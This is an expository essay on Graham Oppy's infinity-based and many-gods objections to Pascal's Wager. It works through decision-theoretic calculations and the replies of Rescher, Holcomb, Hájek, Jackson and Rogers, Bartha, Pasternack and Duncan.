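# Graham Oppy's many-gods and infinite-utility objections to Pascal's Wager

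## The Wager and what Oppy set out to show

Pascal's Wager is an argument for believing in God that rests on what a person stands to gain rather than on evidence. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, left it among the unfinished notes now known as the *Pensées*. Earlier philosophers had tried to prove that God exists. Pascal wanted to show that a person ought to believe, or at least take steps towards believing, because the possible reward is an eternity of happiness and the person gives up little to pursue it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes several arguments of this sort from the same few pages of notes. The name usually refers to the one that multiplies an infinite reward by a probability.

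Graham Oppy, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, has criticised the argument in print since 1991. He has many objections, but the central ones concern infinity. Almost anything a person does has some chance of leading to the infinite reward, and other possible gods might give the same reward for different behaviour. If so, the infinite reward that gives the Wager its force also invalidates its calculation.

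### The calculation

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. It uses a credence for each way the world might be (the probability the person assigns to it) and a utility for each outcome (a number for how much the person values it). The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The standard advice is to take the action with the highest expected utility. For example, a bet on a fair coin toss might cost a dollar to enter and pay three dollars on heads. The player gains two dollars or loses one, so for someone who values money at face value, the expected utility is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = ½. Staying out has an expected utility of 0, so the person should play.

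Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.001 to God's existence. Suppose also that an unbelieving life in a godless world has a value of 0, and that a religious life requires giving up 10 units of whatever this person cares about.

| | God exists (0.001) | God does not exist (0.999) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | −10 |
| Do not wager for God | 0 | 0 |

The expected utilities are:

Wager for God: 0.001 × ∞ + 0.999 × (−10) = ∞ − 9.99 = ∞

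Do not wager for God: 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 0 = 0

So the person should wager. The conclusion would be the same if the 0.001 were one in a trillion, since the first line would still come to ∞, or if the 10 were ten million.

If the prize is finite, whether to wager depends on its size and the person's credence, and an unbeliever can dispute those numbers. With a prize of 5,000 in place of ∞, wagering is worth 5 − 9.99 = −4.99, so the person should decline. If the prize is 20,000, the total is 10.01, which makes wagering a good bet. But if the credence is then lowered to one in ten thousand, the total is 2 − 9.999 = −7.999, and wagering is a bad bet again. With an infinite prize, anyone with an ordinary positive credence, however low, can no longer avoid the wager by disputing the numbers.

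In the table, "wager for God" cannot simply mean "believe", since nobody can believe at will. Pascal advised keeping company with believers, going to mass, and letting belief follow. The value in the lower left cell is open to dispute. The usual table has a finite number there, and any finite number gives the same result, but some readers put minus infinity because Pascal speaks of misery and even of hell for those who refuse.

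The calculation leans on some unusual arithmetic, and the later objections lean on it too:

- ∞ + r = ∞, for any real number r.
- r × ∞ = ∞, for any positive real number r.
- ∞ − ∞ is undefined.
- ∞ × an infinitesimal is undefined. (An infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.)

The first rule fits Pascal's own remark that a unit joined to infinity adds nothing to it. It also explains the third rule. Since ∞ + 5 and ∞ + 7 are both ∞, subtracting ∞ from ∞ could leave 5, 7 or anything else. As for the fourth, Oppy argues in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* (2018) that there is no satisfactory way to say which finite number the infinitely large and the infinitely small would cancel out to. By the usual convention, though, 0 × ∞ = 0, so for strict atheists, whose credence is exactly zero, wagering is worth −10 and the argument gives them no reason to wager.

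Under these rules, the calculation can fail in two ways. If two actions both have an expected utility of ∞, they tie, and maximising expected utility gives no reason to choose one over the other. If a sum contains ∞ − ∞, it is undefined and cannot be compared with anything. Some of Oppy's objections produce ties and others produce undefined sums, and the remedies that defenders propose for ties do not necessarily help with undefined sums.

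### Rescher's defence

An obvious way to resist the Wager is to reject one of the inputs to its decision table. Nicholas Rescher, in his 1985 book *Pascal's Wager*, did not think such objections mattered much. He thought critics had misread Pascal by assuming that he was offering reasons to move every rational person. On Rescher's account, Pascal was writing for the worldly freethinkers of his own social circle, who allowed that the Christian God might exist, held conventional views about what that God would do, and looked after their own interests.

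Rescher lists people whom the Wager will not persuade, including convinced atheists, hedonists who care only about the present moment, people who trust that a forgiving God would reward everyone anyway, radical sceptics, people who refuse to calculate about such things, and followers of other religions, such as Zoroastrians. He does not consider this a defect, because Pascal was addressing people who grant the Wager's assumptions, and they ought to accept its conclusion.

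Oppy, in *On Rescher On Pascal's Wager*, set out to show that this defence fails. He first spells out what such a person has to grant:

1. If God exists, the value of betting on God is infinite.
2. The probability that God exists is "finite", by which Oppy means positive and not infinitesimal.
3. There are only two possibilities to consider: the traditional Christian God, or no deities at all.
4. It is always reasonable to maximise expected utility.
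5. No theoretical considerations, meaning evidence and argument about what is true, can decide whether God exists.

Oppy grants, at least for the sake of argument, that anyone who accepts all five is committed to believing in God. He asks what that person should do on finding this out.

He offers a parallel. Imagine someone who believes that morality has an objective foundation, and that it has one only if there is a God, but who thinks it quite unclear whether there is a God. The first two beliefs entail that God exists, so they conflict with the person's uncertainty. This inconsistency shows that the person should revise at least one of the three attitudes, but it doesn't show which one, so it isn't in itself a good reason to believe in God. The case for being unsure about God may be strong and the case for one of the other two beliefs weak, and then the sensible thing is to drop the weak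 one.

When Rescher calls the Wager a success, he could mean either that people who accept the five assumptions contradict themselves unless they believe in God, or that believing in God is, all things considered, the most rational thing for them to do. Oppy grants the first claim but thinks it is worth very little, since any valid argument for the same conclusion would be equally good by that measure. He asks, "What's so great about getting very stupid people to believe in God?" Establishing the second claim would be an achievement, but it requires asking whether anybody should accept all five assumptions together.

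Oppy thinks that nobody should, because the fifth undermines the second and third. Rescher stresses that Pascal regards theoretical reason as "utterly impotent" on this subject. If so, the freethinker can't use reason to narrow the table to the Christian God and no god, because reason is just as powerless to rule out any number of other gods. And since reason can't rank these candidates, Oppy sees no grounds for giving any one of them more than an infinitesimal credence.

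This is a good reply to Rescher, but it works only if reason is completely helpless. Someone who finds the evidence inconclusive but not worthless could hold a milder version of the fifth assumption and still think some gods far more likely than others. Historians of the argument also disagree about whether Rescher's audience ever existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Franklin holds that the men of the world in the Paris of 1660 saw only Catholicism and atheism as live possibilities, while Paul Saka answers that they knew perfectly well about Judaism, Islam, paganism and several kinds of Protestantism. Even if Franklin is right about what these readers took for granted, Oppy was asking whether they should have taken it for granted.

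### Holcomb and the charge of "logicism"

Harmon Holcomb, the next critic, also rejected the Wager. In *To Bet the Impossible Bet* (1994), he argued that it is an impossible bet, like squaring the circle, rather than a bad one. He reasoned that in a real bet, what a person bets is different from what the person bets on. In the Wager, believing has to be both, because a person bets by believing and also bets on believing.

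Oppy (1996), in *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)*, answers with the example of a two-horse race. Suppose that someone wins a large reward for predicting the winner and loses nothing for a wrong prediction. By predicting that Horse 1 will win, they bet on Horse 1, not on the prediction. In the same way, someone who comes to believe in God bets on God's existence, and the stake, if there is one, is the quality of the believer's life. This seems right, and it resolves the puzzle. Oppy says that if anything in the Wager is incoherent, it is the infinite utility.

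Holcomb also accused Oppy himself of "logicism", that is, of judging the argument by the norms of logic alone, with no regard for how people in actual circumstances make up their minds. His examples were infinitesimal probabilities, alternative gods that neither believers nor unbelievers take seriously, and the demand that every theological claim have its own sound argument. On Holcomb's view, people have to choose between the options they can see, and a philosopher's imaginary doubts don't help them choose. Others have since felt the same irritation. In *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, Franklin contrasts philosophers who play with strange gods and infinitesimals with the safety engineers of nuclear power plants, who cannot indulge in such speculation.

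Oppy's reply begins by distinguishing theoretical reason, which concerns what to believe and is guided by truth and evidence, from practical reason, which concerns what to do given a person's beliefs and desires. Decision theory belongs to practical reason, so anyone who checks whether the Wager maximises expected utility is judging it as practical reasoning. But the calculation also needs probabilities. If theoretical reason gave no guidance about God, no number between 0 and 1 would be better than any other, and the calculation would have no probability to use. Oppy therefore reads Pascal more mildly than he had in 1991, as holding that evidence and argument cannot settle the question for unbelievers but can inform their credence.

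Oppy then turns to the atheists and agnostics whom the Wager is supposed to convert. He says they have ordinary grounds for doubting that the Christian God exists, such as the problem of evil and the lack of good evidence, and that those grounds leave the Christian God hardly more likely to exist than many other possible gods. He thinks this judgment is part of their view, and that they do not invent alternative gods to dodge an argument. This answers Holcomb well on rival gods but less well on infinitesimals, which few unbelievers can ever have had in mind. By 2006 Oppy was leaving open whether any actual person reasonably has an infinitesimal credence.

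He did concede one point to Holcomb. In the last endnote of the 1996 reply, he agrees that his earlier paper showed some tendency towards "logicist" criticism of theists, as though their belief were itself unreasonable, and says he now regards the tendency as mistaken. It shows at the end of the earlier paper, which suggests that people with no independent arguments for God should perhaps question their own belief. From 1996 on, his target is narrower. He accepts that theists may be perfectly reasonable and may have good reason to prefer their God to the alternatives, but he denies that the Wager should move atheists and agnostics.

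### Which objection appears where

Summaries of Oppy tend to run his writings together, and the dates don't help. The *International Journal for Philosophy of Religion* printed *On Rescher on Pascal's wager* in volume 30, in 1991. An online reprint has 1990, Oppy himself cites it under that year, and so does the Stanford Encyclopedia. There is only one paper. His main objections involving infinity are spread over his writings as follows:

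| | 1991 | 1996 | 2006 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other actions tie with wagering | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other gods are possible | Yes, chiefly to shrink the credence in each | Yes, with a table of rival infinite rewards | Yes | Yes |
| The credence may be infinitesimal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Oppy's 1991 paper on Rescher does not include the argument that all actions tie in expected utility, since each has some chance of ending in belief. He takes up that argument in his reply to Holcomb and credits it to Antony Duff, who published it in 1986.

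Oppy (2006) credits Duff again in a newly written chapter on the Wager in *Arguing about Gods*. In the book, he applies the narrower target to arguments about God in general. He counts an argument as successful only if it ought to change the minds of people who already hold reasonable views on the question. Oppy, an atheist, thinks that no argument on either side has met this standard and that the Wager falls far short of it.

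Several of the chapter's objections have nothing to do with infinity. One is that people are engaging in wishful thinking if they raise their credence in God from almost zero to more than one half because they want the reward. Others are that people may not be rationally required to value salvation infinitely, that many people have only a vague range of credences in God, and that God may not want to reward a belief that began in self-interest.

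By 2018, in his chapter *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, Oppy was setting such worries aside. He singles out the three objections in the table as particularly formidable and observes that they all depend on the ∞ in the calculation.

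## Why almost every action ties with wagering

The Wager's table has two rows, one for wagering and one for not wagering, but people have other choices. They can, for instance, leave the matter to chance. Suppose that the person in the earlier example, whose credence in God is 0.001, tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Wagering has an expected utility of ∞ and not wagering has one of 0, so the toss is worth:

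½ × ∞ + ½ × 0 = ∞

The toss therefore ties with wagering outright. Decision theorists call a plan of this kind a mixed strategy.

The ½ makes no difference to the result. Alan Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, replaces the coin with a die that has to land on 6, then with a lottery ticket, and then with a meteor that has to quantum-tunnel through a mountain. For a lottery with a million tickets, the sum is:

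1/1,000,000 × ∞ + 999,999/1,000,000 × 0 = ∞

Antony Duff extended the objection to actions that involve no coin or ticket. People with no interest in religion sometimes become religious. Someone who ignores the Wager and goes out for a hamburger might start talking to a priest in the queue, and even someone who tries hard to avoid belief might fail. If the person buying the hamburger thinks lunch has a one-in-a-billion chance of eventually leading to a life of wagering, that chance multiplied by ∞ is still ∞, so going out for the hamburger ties with going to mass. Oppy adopted this argument in *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)* and concluded that the Wager gives no guidance about what to do now, since any action could eventually lead to belief.

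The coin and lottery examples need no assumptions beyond Pascal's own. The hamburger example also assumes that the person has a positive, non-infinitesimal credence that they will end up wagering after eating it. Duff wrote as if this held for everybody, because nothing anyone does can make it certain that they will never believe. Hájek points out that credences belong to particular people, and some people may still feel certain that they will never believe. To cover them, he appeals to regularity, the principle that a rational person gives a credence of 0 only to contradictions. Pascal could use this principle too, since it would explain why everyone should give God's existence a credence above 0.

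Regularity is controversial, though. Hájek and Jackson note in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, their recent survey of the debate, that standard probability theory gives a radium atom probability 0 of decaying at exactly noon, although it could happen. But Duff's argument doesn't need the principle, because it applies to anyone who in fact gives some small chance to a future conversion, and that must include most of the people Pascal wanted to persuade.

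Some philosophers hold that people cannot have credences about their own choices while they are still deliberating. If so, the expected utility of continuing to deliberate is undefined. Hájek and Jackson reply that this does not help Pascal, because ∞ is not greater than an undefined quantity, so the calculation still doesn't rank wagering first. They grant him only that the calculation still rules out any action that the person is certain will never lead to wagering, because its expected utility is finite.

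### Tossing again after tails

Bradley Monton argued in 2011 that if the coin lands tails, the person has lost the prospect of an infinite reward and is back where they started. If tossing the coin was reasonable before, it is reasonable again, and so on until it lands heads. The chance of n tails in a row is (½)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so with probability 1 the person ends up wagering. The same is true for a die with any fixed number of sides.

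In an exchange described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robertson answered in 2012 that the chance of wagering could fall from one trial to the next. Suppose the person rolls a four-sided die, then a nine-sided one, then a sixteen-sided one and so on, and wagers once a 1 comes up. The chance of not yet having wagered is 3/4 after one roll, 2/3 after two and 5/8 after three, and it never drops below 1/2. Easwaran and Monton replied that an idealised person could finish Robertson's infinite series in an instant and would then have to roll again. They proved that if there are uncountably many trials (more than there are whole numbers), each with some chance of success, the person wagers with probability 1. They admit that nobody could actually do this, but they think people should do what an ideal version of themselves would end up doing.

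They need the idealisation because real people die. Someone who rolls a million-sided die every day for eighty years has only about a 3% chance of ever rolling a 1. Monton's larger problem is that he assumes tails leaves the person with a finite expected utility. If Duff is right about hamburgers, the expected utility is still infinite, because the person might still come to wager in some other way. Hájek had already pointed out in 2003 that when the coin lands the wrong way, the expectation is still infinite whatever the person does next. So Monton can answer the coin and die cases, but not the argument that every action ties.

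### The tie-breaking rule

The coin toss is only half as likely to win the infinite reward as wagering outright. To account for this difference, George Schlesinger proposed in 1994 that, among actions of infinite expected utility, a person should choose the one most likely to win the infinite reward. In the example, wagering outright has a probability of 0.001 of winning it and the toss has 0.0005, so under this rule the person should wager outright. Hájek finds the rule plausible and says Pascal might have done well to adopt it, but Pascal's own argument does not contain it.

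Oppy replies in the 1996 paper that the rule is "no part of standard decision theory", and that it is better to keep infinite utilities out of the theory than to add special rules for them. One of his reasons is the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if the first head comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Yet most people would not pay more than about $20 to play.

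This reply counts against the Wager as much as against the rule. As Hájek and Jackson explain, the standard axioms already exclude infinite utilities. If someone prefers salvation to a dollar, and a dollar to nothing, the axioms require some probability of salvation to be exactly as good as the dollar. If salvation has infinite utility, no probability meets this requirement, because any positive chance of salvation is better than the dollar and a zero chance is worse. A defender of the Wager who accepts infinite utility has therefore already departed from the standard theory, and adding the rule is only a small further departure.

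Excluding infinite utilities is also harder than it looks. If someone gives Pascal's assumptions even a tiny positive credence, that credence multiplied by ∞ is still ∞, and every action ties again. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this "Pascal's Revenge". To escape it, Oppy would have to give zero credence to the idea that a reward could have infinite utility.

The tie-breaking rule also ignores any harm or sacrifice an action involves. Suppose a parent already has a 90% chance of salvation, and could raise it to 90.1% by abandoning their young children to enter a monastery. The rule requires the parent to go, although staying seems reasonable.

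The Wager needs the strong rule, on which no finite loss matters. A defender might retreat to the weaker rule of taking the likelier route to the prize when the losses are equal, but wagering and tossing the coin have different losses. In the example, if we count only the godless world, wagering has an expected loss of 9.99 and the toss has half that.

Still, the monastery case does not clearly refute the strong rule. Ordinary decision theory would also recommend leaving the children if the prize were finite but worth more than a thousand times the loss from leaving them. Perhaps people who refuse do not value any prize that highly, or do not regard loyalty as something to trade. That would not help Pascal much, though, because they don't have the preferences that his ∞ is supposed to represent.

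Hájek and Jackson raise a further problem about how to specify a person's options. If people can only make wagering more or less likely, the rule requires them to choose the action most likely to lead to it, but it is unclear whether that action is trying to wager, intending to wager or something else. Some comparisons are easy: going to mass is surely a better route to belief than going out for a hamburger. But the rule also requires much finer comparisons. If attending mass in a distant cathedral were more likely, by one chance in a billion, to produce lasting belief, the person would have to go there, however burdensome the trip. With finite stakes, people can safely ignore differences that small.

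### Jackson and Rogers's defence

Jackson and Rogers (2019) argue in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager* that the problem with mixed strategies is "structural, but not substantive". They think the ties reveal a defect in how decision theory handles infinity, and that this defect leaves the Wager's basic reasoning intact.

They give two examples. In the first, a person chooses between an eternity of moderate happiness, like the feeling of getting a good grade, and an eternity of ecstasy, like the best moment of a wedding day. In the second, the person chooses between trying for one of two equally pleasant heavens, with a 0.000001 chance of getting into one and a 0.999999 chance of getting into the other, and is annihilated if they don't get in. If every infinite prospect is worth ∞, both choices are ties, but the person should clearly choose ecstasy in the first case and the likelier heaven in the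 second.

Their remedy is to treat heaven as a finite amount of pleasure per day and to compare the options over longer and longer periods. If moderate happiness is worth 1 unit a day and ecstasy 100, the ratio between them is 1:100 however long they last. The same method ranks wagering above the coin toss. Suppose that salvation is worth 1 unit a day for T days, and keep the other numbers from the example. Wagering is then worth 0.001 × T − 9.99, and the toss is worth half that. Once T passes 9,990 days, wagering is worth more than the toss, and the difference grows without limit as T increases.

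Oppy can agree that the two heavens are not equally good bets, and take that as one more reason to keep ∞ out of decision theory. But the complaint about special rules, which was raised against the tie-breaking rule, is much weaker here, because Jackson and Rogers multiply finite values by probabilities, as decision theorists always do. They also address the difficulty of believing at will by saying that a person should multiply in the probability that an attempt to convert will succeed. People would still have to estimate that probability, as they do with other probabilities in ordinary decisions.

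The problem of earthly sacrifices is harder for them. Over a long enough afterlife, an extra 0.1% chance of heaven outweighs any earthly sacrifice, so their method also implies that the parent should enter the monastery. Their example of the two heavens does not support that verdict, since neither heaven requires a greater sacrifice than the other. They have shown that probability should matter when the prize is infinite, which refutes the claim that all actions are equally good, but not that a tiny gain in probability should outweigh every finite sacrifice.

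### Hájek's dilemma

Jackson and Rogers's method also conflicts with Pascal's view of salvation as the best thing possible. If a heaven of 100 units a day is better than a heaven of 1 unit a day, a heaven of 101 would be better still.

Hájek generalises this into a dilemma. Pascal needs a reward that addition cannot increase, so that nothing could be better than salvation. He also needs it to lose value when multiplied by a probability below 1, so that a coin toss for salvation is worse than salvation itself. ∞ has only the first property, and ordinary finite numbers have only the second. No number seems able to have both, because if adding salvation's value to itself made no difference, then 2 × s = s, and halving both sides gives s = ½ × s, so the coin toss would again tie with salvation.

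Hájek tried several substitutes for ∞. One is to give each outcome a pair of values, an earthly one and a heavenly one, with salvation worth 1 unit of heavenly value and everything else worth 0. A person compares heavenly values first and looks at earthly values only to settle a tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second. If a religious life costs 10 earthly units whether or not God exists, the options in the example are:

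- Wager outright: (−10, 0.001)
- Toss a coin: (−5, 0.0005)
- Do not wager: (0, 0)

Wagering beats the coin toss because its expected heavenly value is 0.001, twice the coin toss's 0.0005. The pairs therefore escape Duff's objection. The tie would return if the heavenly value were ∞, but Hájek sets it at 1.

Oppy's verdict on the pairs is doubtful. In *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, he cites Hájek to support the claim that, with such substitutes, the result depends on the exact probability and utility a person starts with. But Hájek shows that any credence above 0 is enough with the pairs, as long as there is only one god to consider. Hájek's own objection is that salvation is no longer the best thing possible. If there can be two kinds of value, there can be a third that outranks both, and a reward containing some of it would be far better than Pascal's heaven. The pairs also leave the problem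 of earthly losses unsolved, since the smallest gain in heavenly value outweighs any such loss.

Another substitute comes from the surreal numbers, devised by the mathematician John Conway, which include infinite numbers that behave much like finite ones. If ω is one of them, ω/2 is smaller than ω and ω + 1 is larger. If salvation is worth ω, wagering in the example is worth 0.001 × ω − 9.99, and the coin toss is worth less, at 0.0005 × ω − 4.995. Eating a hamburger that might lead to conversion still has infinite expected utility, but much less than wagering. The drawback is again that salvation could be better. A reward of ω + 1 would be greater than ω, and a reward of ω² would be ω times as great.

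Many defenders now accept this drawback. According to Hájek and Jackson, Jackson and Rogers would sooner give up the claim that salvation is the best thing possible than the claim that a 0.9 chance of ∞ is better than a 0.1 chance, because they find the second claim much more plausible. Michael Rota suggests that salvation might be the best thing for humans as they are, even if greater goods are conceivable. Sylvia Wenmackers observes that a larger number on the utility scale need not correspond to any reward that could exist. These seem reasonable defences of a wager, though the first gives up part of what Pascal believed.

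Hájek and Jackson also mention Hájek's 2018 version, which keeps salvation as the best thing possible and gives damnation a utility of −∞. They note that it fits badly with Pascal's remark that God's justice to the outcast is less vast than his mercy to the elect. Duff's reasoning may also cause trouble for this version, because if even a person who goes to mass has some chance of being damned, then −∞ enters into the expected utility of every action.

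### Relative utility

In his 2018 chapter, Oppy calls Paul Bartha's approach the best treatment of infinity available to the Wager's supporters. Bartha, in work from 2007, measures outcomes by ratios. The utility of A relative to B, starting from a base point Z, is:

(utility of A − utility of Z) ÷ (utility of B − utility of Z)

If A is worth 30, B is worth 50 and Z is worth 10, the relative utility of A is (30 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10) = ½, so a person should be indifferent between having A for certain and an even chance of B or Z.

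When B is salvation, the division would involve ∞, so Bartha defines the ratio by the person's preferences instead. If the person prefers any chance of salvation, however small, to having A for certain, A has a relative utility of 0. Salvation relative to itself has a relative utility of 1. The Wager's table then contains a 1 where ∞ used to be and a 0 everywhere else. If p is the credence in God, the calculation is:

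- Wager outright: p × 1 = p
- Toss a coin: p/2 × 1 = p/2
- Do neither: 0

Oppy accepts that this removes the tie, as long as credences are ordinary real numbers. He still criticizes infinitesimal credences and the further rule for revising credences that Bartha uses against rival gods.

Relative utility also comes close to what Hájek's dilemma seemed to rule out. On Bartha's definitions, adding a finite good to salvation leaves its relative utility at 1, while halving the chance of salvation halves the relative utility. This is possible because Bartha measures how the person ranks gambles on salvation rather than how much good salvation contains. An infinitely better reward would still have a higher relative utility.

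The ranking, however, has to come from the person's own preferences. Salvation scores 1 and the coin toss ½ only for someone who prefers certain salvation to an even chance of it, and earthly goods score 0 only for someone who would give up any of them for the slightest chance of heaven. The first preference is hard to fault, as Jackson and Rogers's two heavens show, but the second is easier to reject. A parent who stays with their children instead of entering the monastery values an earthly good above 0, and nothing in Bartha's mathematics shows that this is irrational.

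## How other possible gods upset the calculation

The calculations so far have included only one god. Denis Diderot remarked in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason just as Pascal did, and critics have since added other gods to the table. Rivals are easy to invent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that James Cargile proposed, for every real number, a god who prefers contemplating that number to doing anything else.

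Hájek explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* that a rival god is a problem for the Wager only if it offers an infinite reward and its conditions conflict with those of the other gods. Cargile's gods are therefore no problem if they save any believer, whatever number the believer has in mind.

The gods in Oppy's 1991 paper conflict by design. For each natural number n, he describes:

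- Sₙ, who rewards all and only those who live for exactly n years, rounded down
- Tₙ, who rewards all and only those who are among the first n people to die
- Uₙ, who rewards all and only those who are not among the first n people to die
- Wₙ, a group of n gods who reward all and only those who believe that there are n such gods

U₁₀₀ would reward anyone alive today, whatever they did. So if a person gives U₁₀₀ an ordinary positive credence, all their actions have infinite expected utility, even without Duff's point about hamburgers.

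Oppy admits that most of these gods are whimsical. But his premise against Rescher, that someone who thinks reason is powerless on such questions can't rank the candidates, applies to whimsical gods too. He would also defend the stronger claim that the evidence doesn't favour any of them. The premise alone doesn't make the credence in each god infinitesimal, because someone can be unable to rank the gods without judging them equally likely. It still implies that such a person can't rule out the rival gods.

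### A tie or an undefined sum

Rival gods can produce either a tie or an undefined sum, and Oppy gives an example of each in *Arguing about Gods*. His perverse god infinitely rewards all and only those who do not wager on the traditional God. Suppose that the person in the earlier example, whose credence in the traditional God is 0.001, gives this god a credence of one in a million. Then:

Wager: 0.001 × ∞ + 0.999 × (−10) = ∞

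Do not wager: 0.000001 × ∞ + 0.999999 × 0 = ∞

This is a tie. The other example is an evil god who infinitely rewards those who wager on it and infinitely punishes everyone else. Oppy supposes that the traditional God, for its part, infinitely punishes those who wager on the evil god. With the same credences, and leaving out the finite terms:

Wager on the traditional God: 0.001 × ∞ + 0.000001 × (−∞) = ∞ − ∞

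Wager on the evil god: 0.000001 × ∞ + 0.001 × (−∞) = ∞ − ∞

The expected utility of wagering on either god is undefined. If the traditional God merely withholds its reward from people who wager on neither, their expected utility is −∞. Wagering on neither still can't be ranked as the worst option, because −∞ can't be compared with an undefined value.

The tie-breaking rule doesn't help here because it depends only on the chance of an infinite reward, and this person also risks an infinite punishment. Replacing ∞ with a very large finite number, H, gives both wagers a definite value. Wagering on the traditional God is then worth about 0.001 × H − 0.000001 × H, or 0.000999 × H, and wagering on the evil god is worth about −0.000999 × H. Oppy's claim that a large finite prize is no help at all with the many-gods objection therefore seems too strong, though which wager is better then depends on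 how likely the person thinks each god is.

The table in *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)* also includes the possibilities that the traditional God and the Perverse God both exist and that people believe in both. The Perverse God infinitely rewards all and only those who believe in no god. B is the disutility of believing in the traditional God, and C is the disutility of believing in the Perverse God.

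| Option | Wins the infinite reward if | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in God alone | God exists | B | ∞ |
| Believe in the Perverse God alone | never | C | −C |
| Believe in both | God exists | B + C | ∞ |
| Believe in neither | the Perverse God exists | 0 | ∞ |

Three of the four options come out infinite. The exception is believing in the Perverse God alone, which neither god rewards.

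One might choose to believe in neither god because that requires the least sacrifice, but Oppy replies that in other cases a different option will require the least. He claims that any further principle would fail in some similar wager, but he doesn't argue for this. At least one principle gives a clear answer here, which is to believe in whichever of the two gods is likelier to exist, because that gives the best chance of the reward.

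### Gods that nobody takes seriously

Many readers will feel that a perverse god has no place in the table because nobody believes in one. Oppy allows that perhaps nobody has ever given such a god a credence above one in ten billion. But Pascal's argument is meant to work for any ordinary positive credence, however low, and Oppy shows that the same form of argument can be used against wagering:

1. A person must either wager for the traditional God or not.
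2. Not wagering has infinite utility if a perverse god exists. All the other outcomes have less.
3. The credence in a perverse god should be positive and not infinitesimal.
4. Rationality requires maximising expected utility.
5. So the person should not wager for the traditional God.

With a credence of one in ten billion, the table is:

| | A perverse god exists | No perverse god exists |
|---|---|---|
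| Wager for the traditional God | −10 | −10 |
| Do not wager for the traditional God | ∞ | 0 |

In the table with the perverse god, wagering is worth −10 and not wagering is worth ∞. The table leaves out the traditional God, just as Pascal's leaves out the perverse god, and Oppy explains in a footnote that he is following Pascal's model. He argues that anyone who accepts Pascal's argument has to say what is wrong with this one, though he isn't recommending unbelief on these grounds. The only promising premise to reject is the third. A defender would then have to hold that the traditional God deserves an ordinary credence while the perverse god deserves zero or an infinitesimal. Oppy doubts that many unbelievers think the two differ so much in probability.

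Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, recounts that Jeff Jordan, a defender of the Wager, compares invented gods to the possibility that a tossed coin will land on its edge. People sensibly ignore that possibility, and Jordan thinks they may also ignore gods who lack "the backing of a living tradition", because generations of inquirers have not examined them. Pasternack replies that tradition also held for centuries that demons spread disease, and that an appeal to tradition won't impress atheists.

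The comparison with the coin is also weak. People ignore the chance that a coin will land on its edge because little depends on it. If that outcome paid an infinite prize, it would matter more than heads and tails together.

Pasternack would rather exclude rival gods by appealing to what a wagerer already assumes. For instance, a trickster god who hands out rewards on a whim can't go in the table, because no fixed outcome follows from choosing it. He also excludes a god for whom wearing purple slippers indoors really is the most important thing in life. To accept that god, wagerers would have to accept that their own sense of value was hopelessly wrong, and then they couldn't trust their calculations of utility either.

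At most, this shows that nobody can coherently bet on such gods. But a perverse god rewards people simply for not wagering on the traditional God, so nobody has to bet on it to win its reward. Pasternack takes one more test from Kant: practical reasoning may presuppose a universe in which happiness finally goes to those who deserve it. This test might exclude a perverse god, but a god who saves believers and annihilates honest doubters might fail it too.

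### Wagering on theism in general

A defender can concede that the Wager doesn't single out one religion and still claim that it counts against atheism. If every god in the table rewards some kind of believer and none rewards unbelievers, each religion has infinite expected utility and atheism has only finite expected utility. Hájek compares the person choosing a religion to Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either, when it would do better to pick one at random. Jordan calls his version of this argument "ecumenical".

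This is a fair answer to Diderot, whose imam is also a theist, but not to the possibility of gods who reward unbelief. Hájek adds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the reward need not come from a god. A machine that gave everyone infinite pleasure, whatever they believed, would also give atheism an infinite expected utility.

Craig Duncan's 2018 chapter *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, which has the same title as Pasternack's article, uses a "skeptic-favoring god" who saves non-theists and annihilates theists. Non-theists only have to give this god a positive credence, not believe in it.

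The defender might propose a god who saves theists of every kind, which would at least be less arbitrary than a god who saves only Christians. Duncan replies that scriptures usually describe a god who favours their own believers, so they offer little support for a god who favours all theists. He also thinks it unlikely that a morally perfect god would provide too little evidence for theism and then make salvation depend on being a theist.

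### Which god is likelier?

Duncan calls the many-gods objection "ambitious" when it claims that any positive credence in a skeptic-favoring god defeats the Wager. He rejects this version because it ignores relative probabilities. He imagines a choice between two lottery tickets for an infinite prize, one almost certain to win and the other almost certain to lose. This example makes the same point as Jackson and Rogers's two heavens. He adds that any method that explains why the first ticket is better will also favor the more likely god.

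The tie-breaking rule is one such method, but Duncan prefers to make the value of salvation an arbitrarily large finite number, H. Let c be the credence in a god who saves only Christians and s the credence in the skeptic-favoring god. The difference in expected utility between Christianity and non-theism is then:

H × (c − s) + a modest finite amount

If c is 0.00002 and s is 0.00001, the first term is 0.00001 × H, which grows without limit as H increases. With a large enough H, Christianity wins easily, even though both gods are very unlikely. If the two credences are swapped, Christianity loses easily for the same reason.

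Some defenders of the wager think they can show that Pascal's God is more likely to exist than its rivals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Lycan and George Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect being is the simplest hypothesis because perfection implies all the other traditional attributes of God. Even if they are right, we can't infer from this simplicity whom a perfect being would save.

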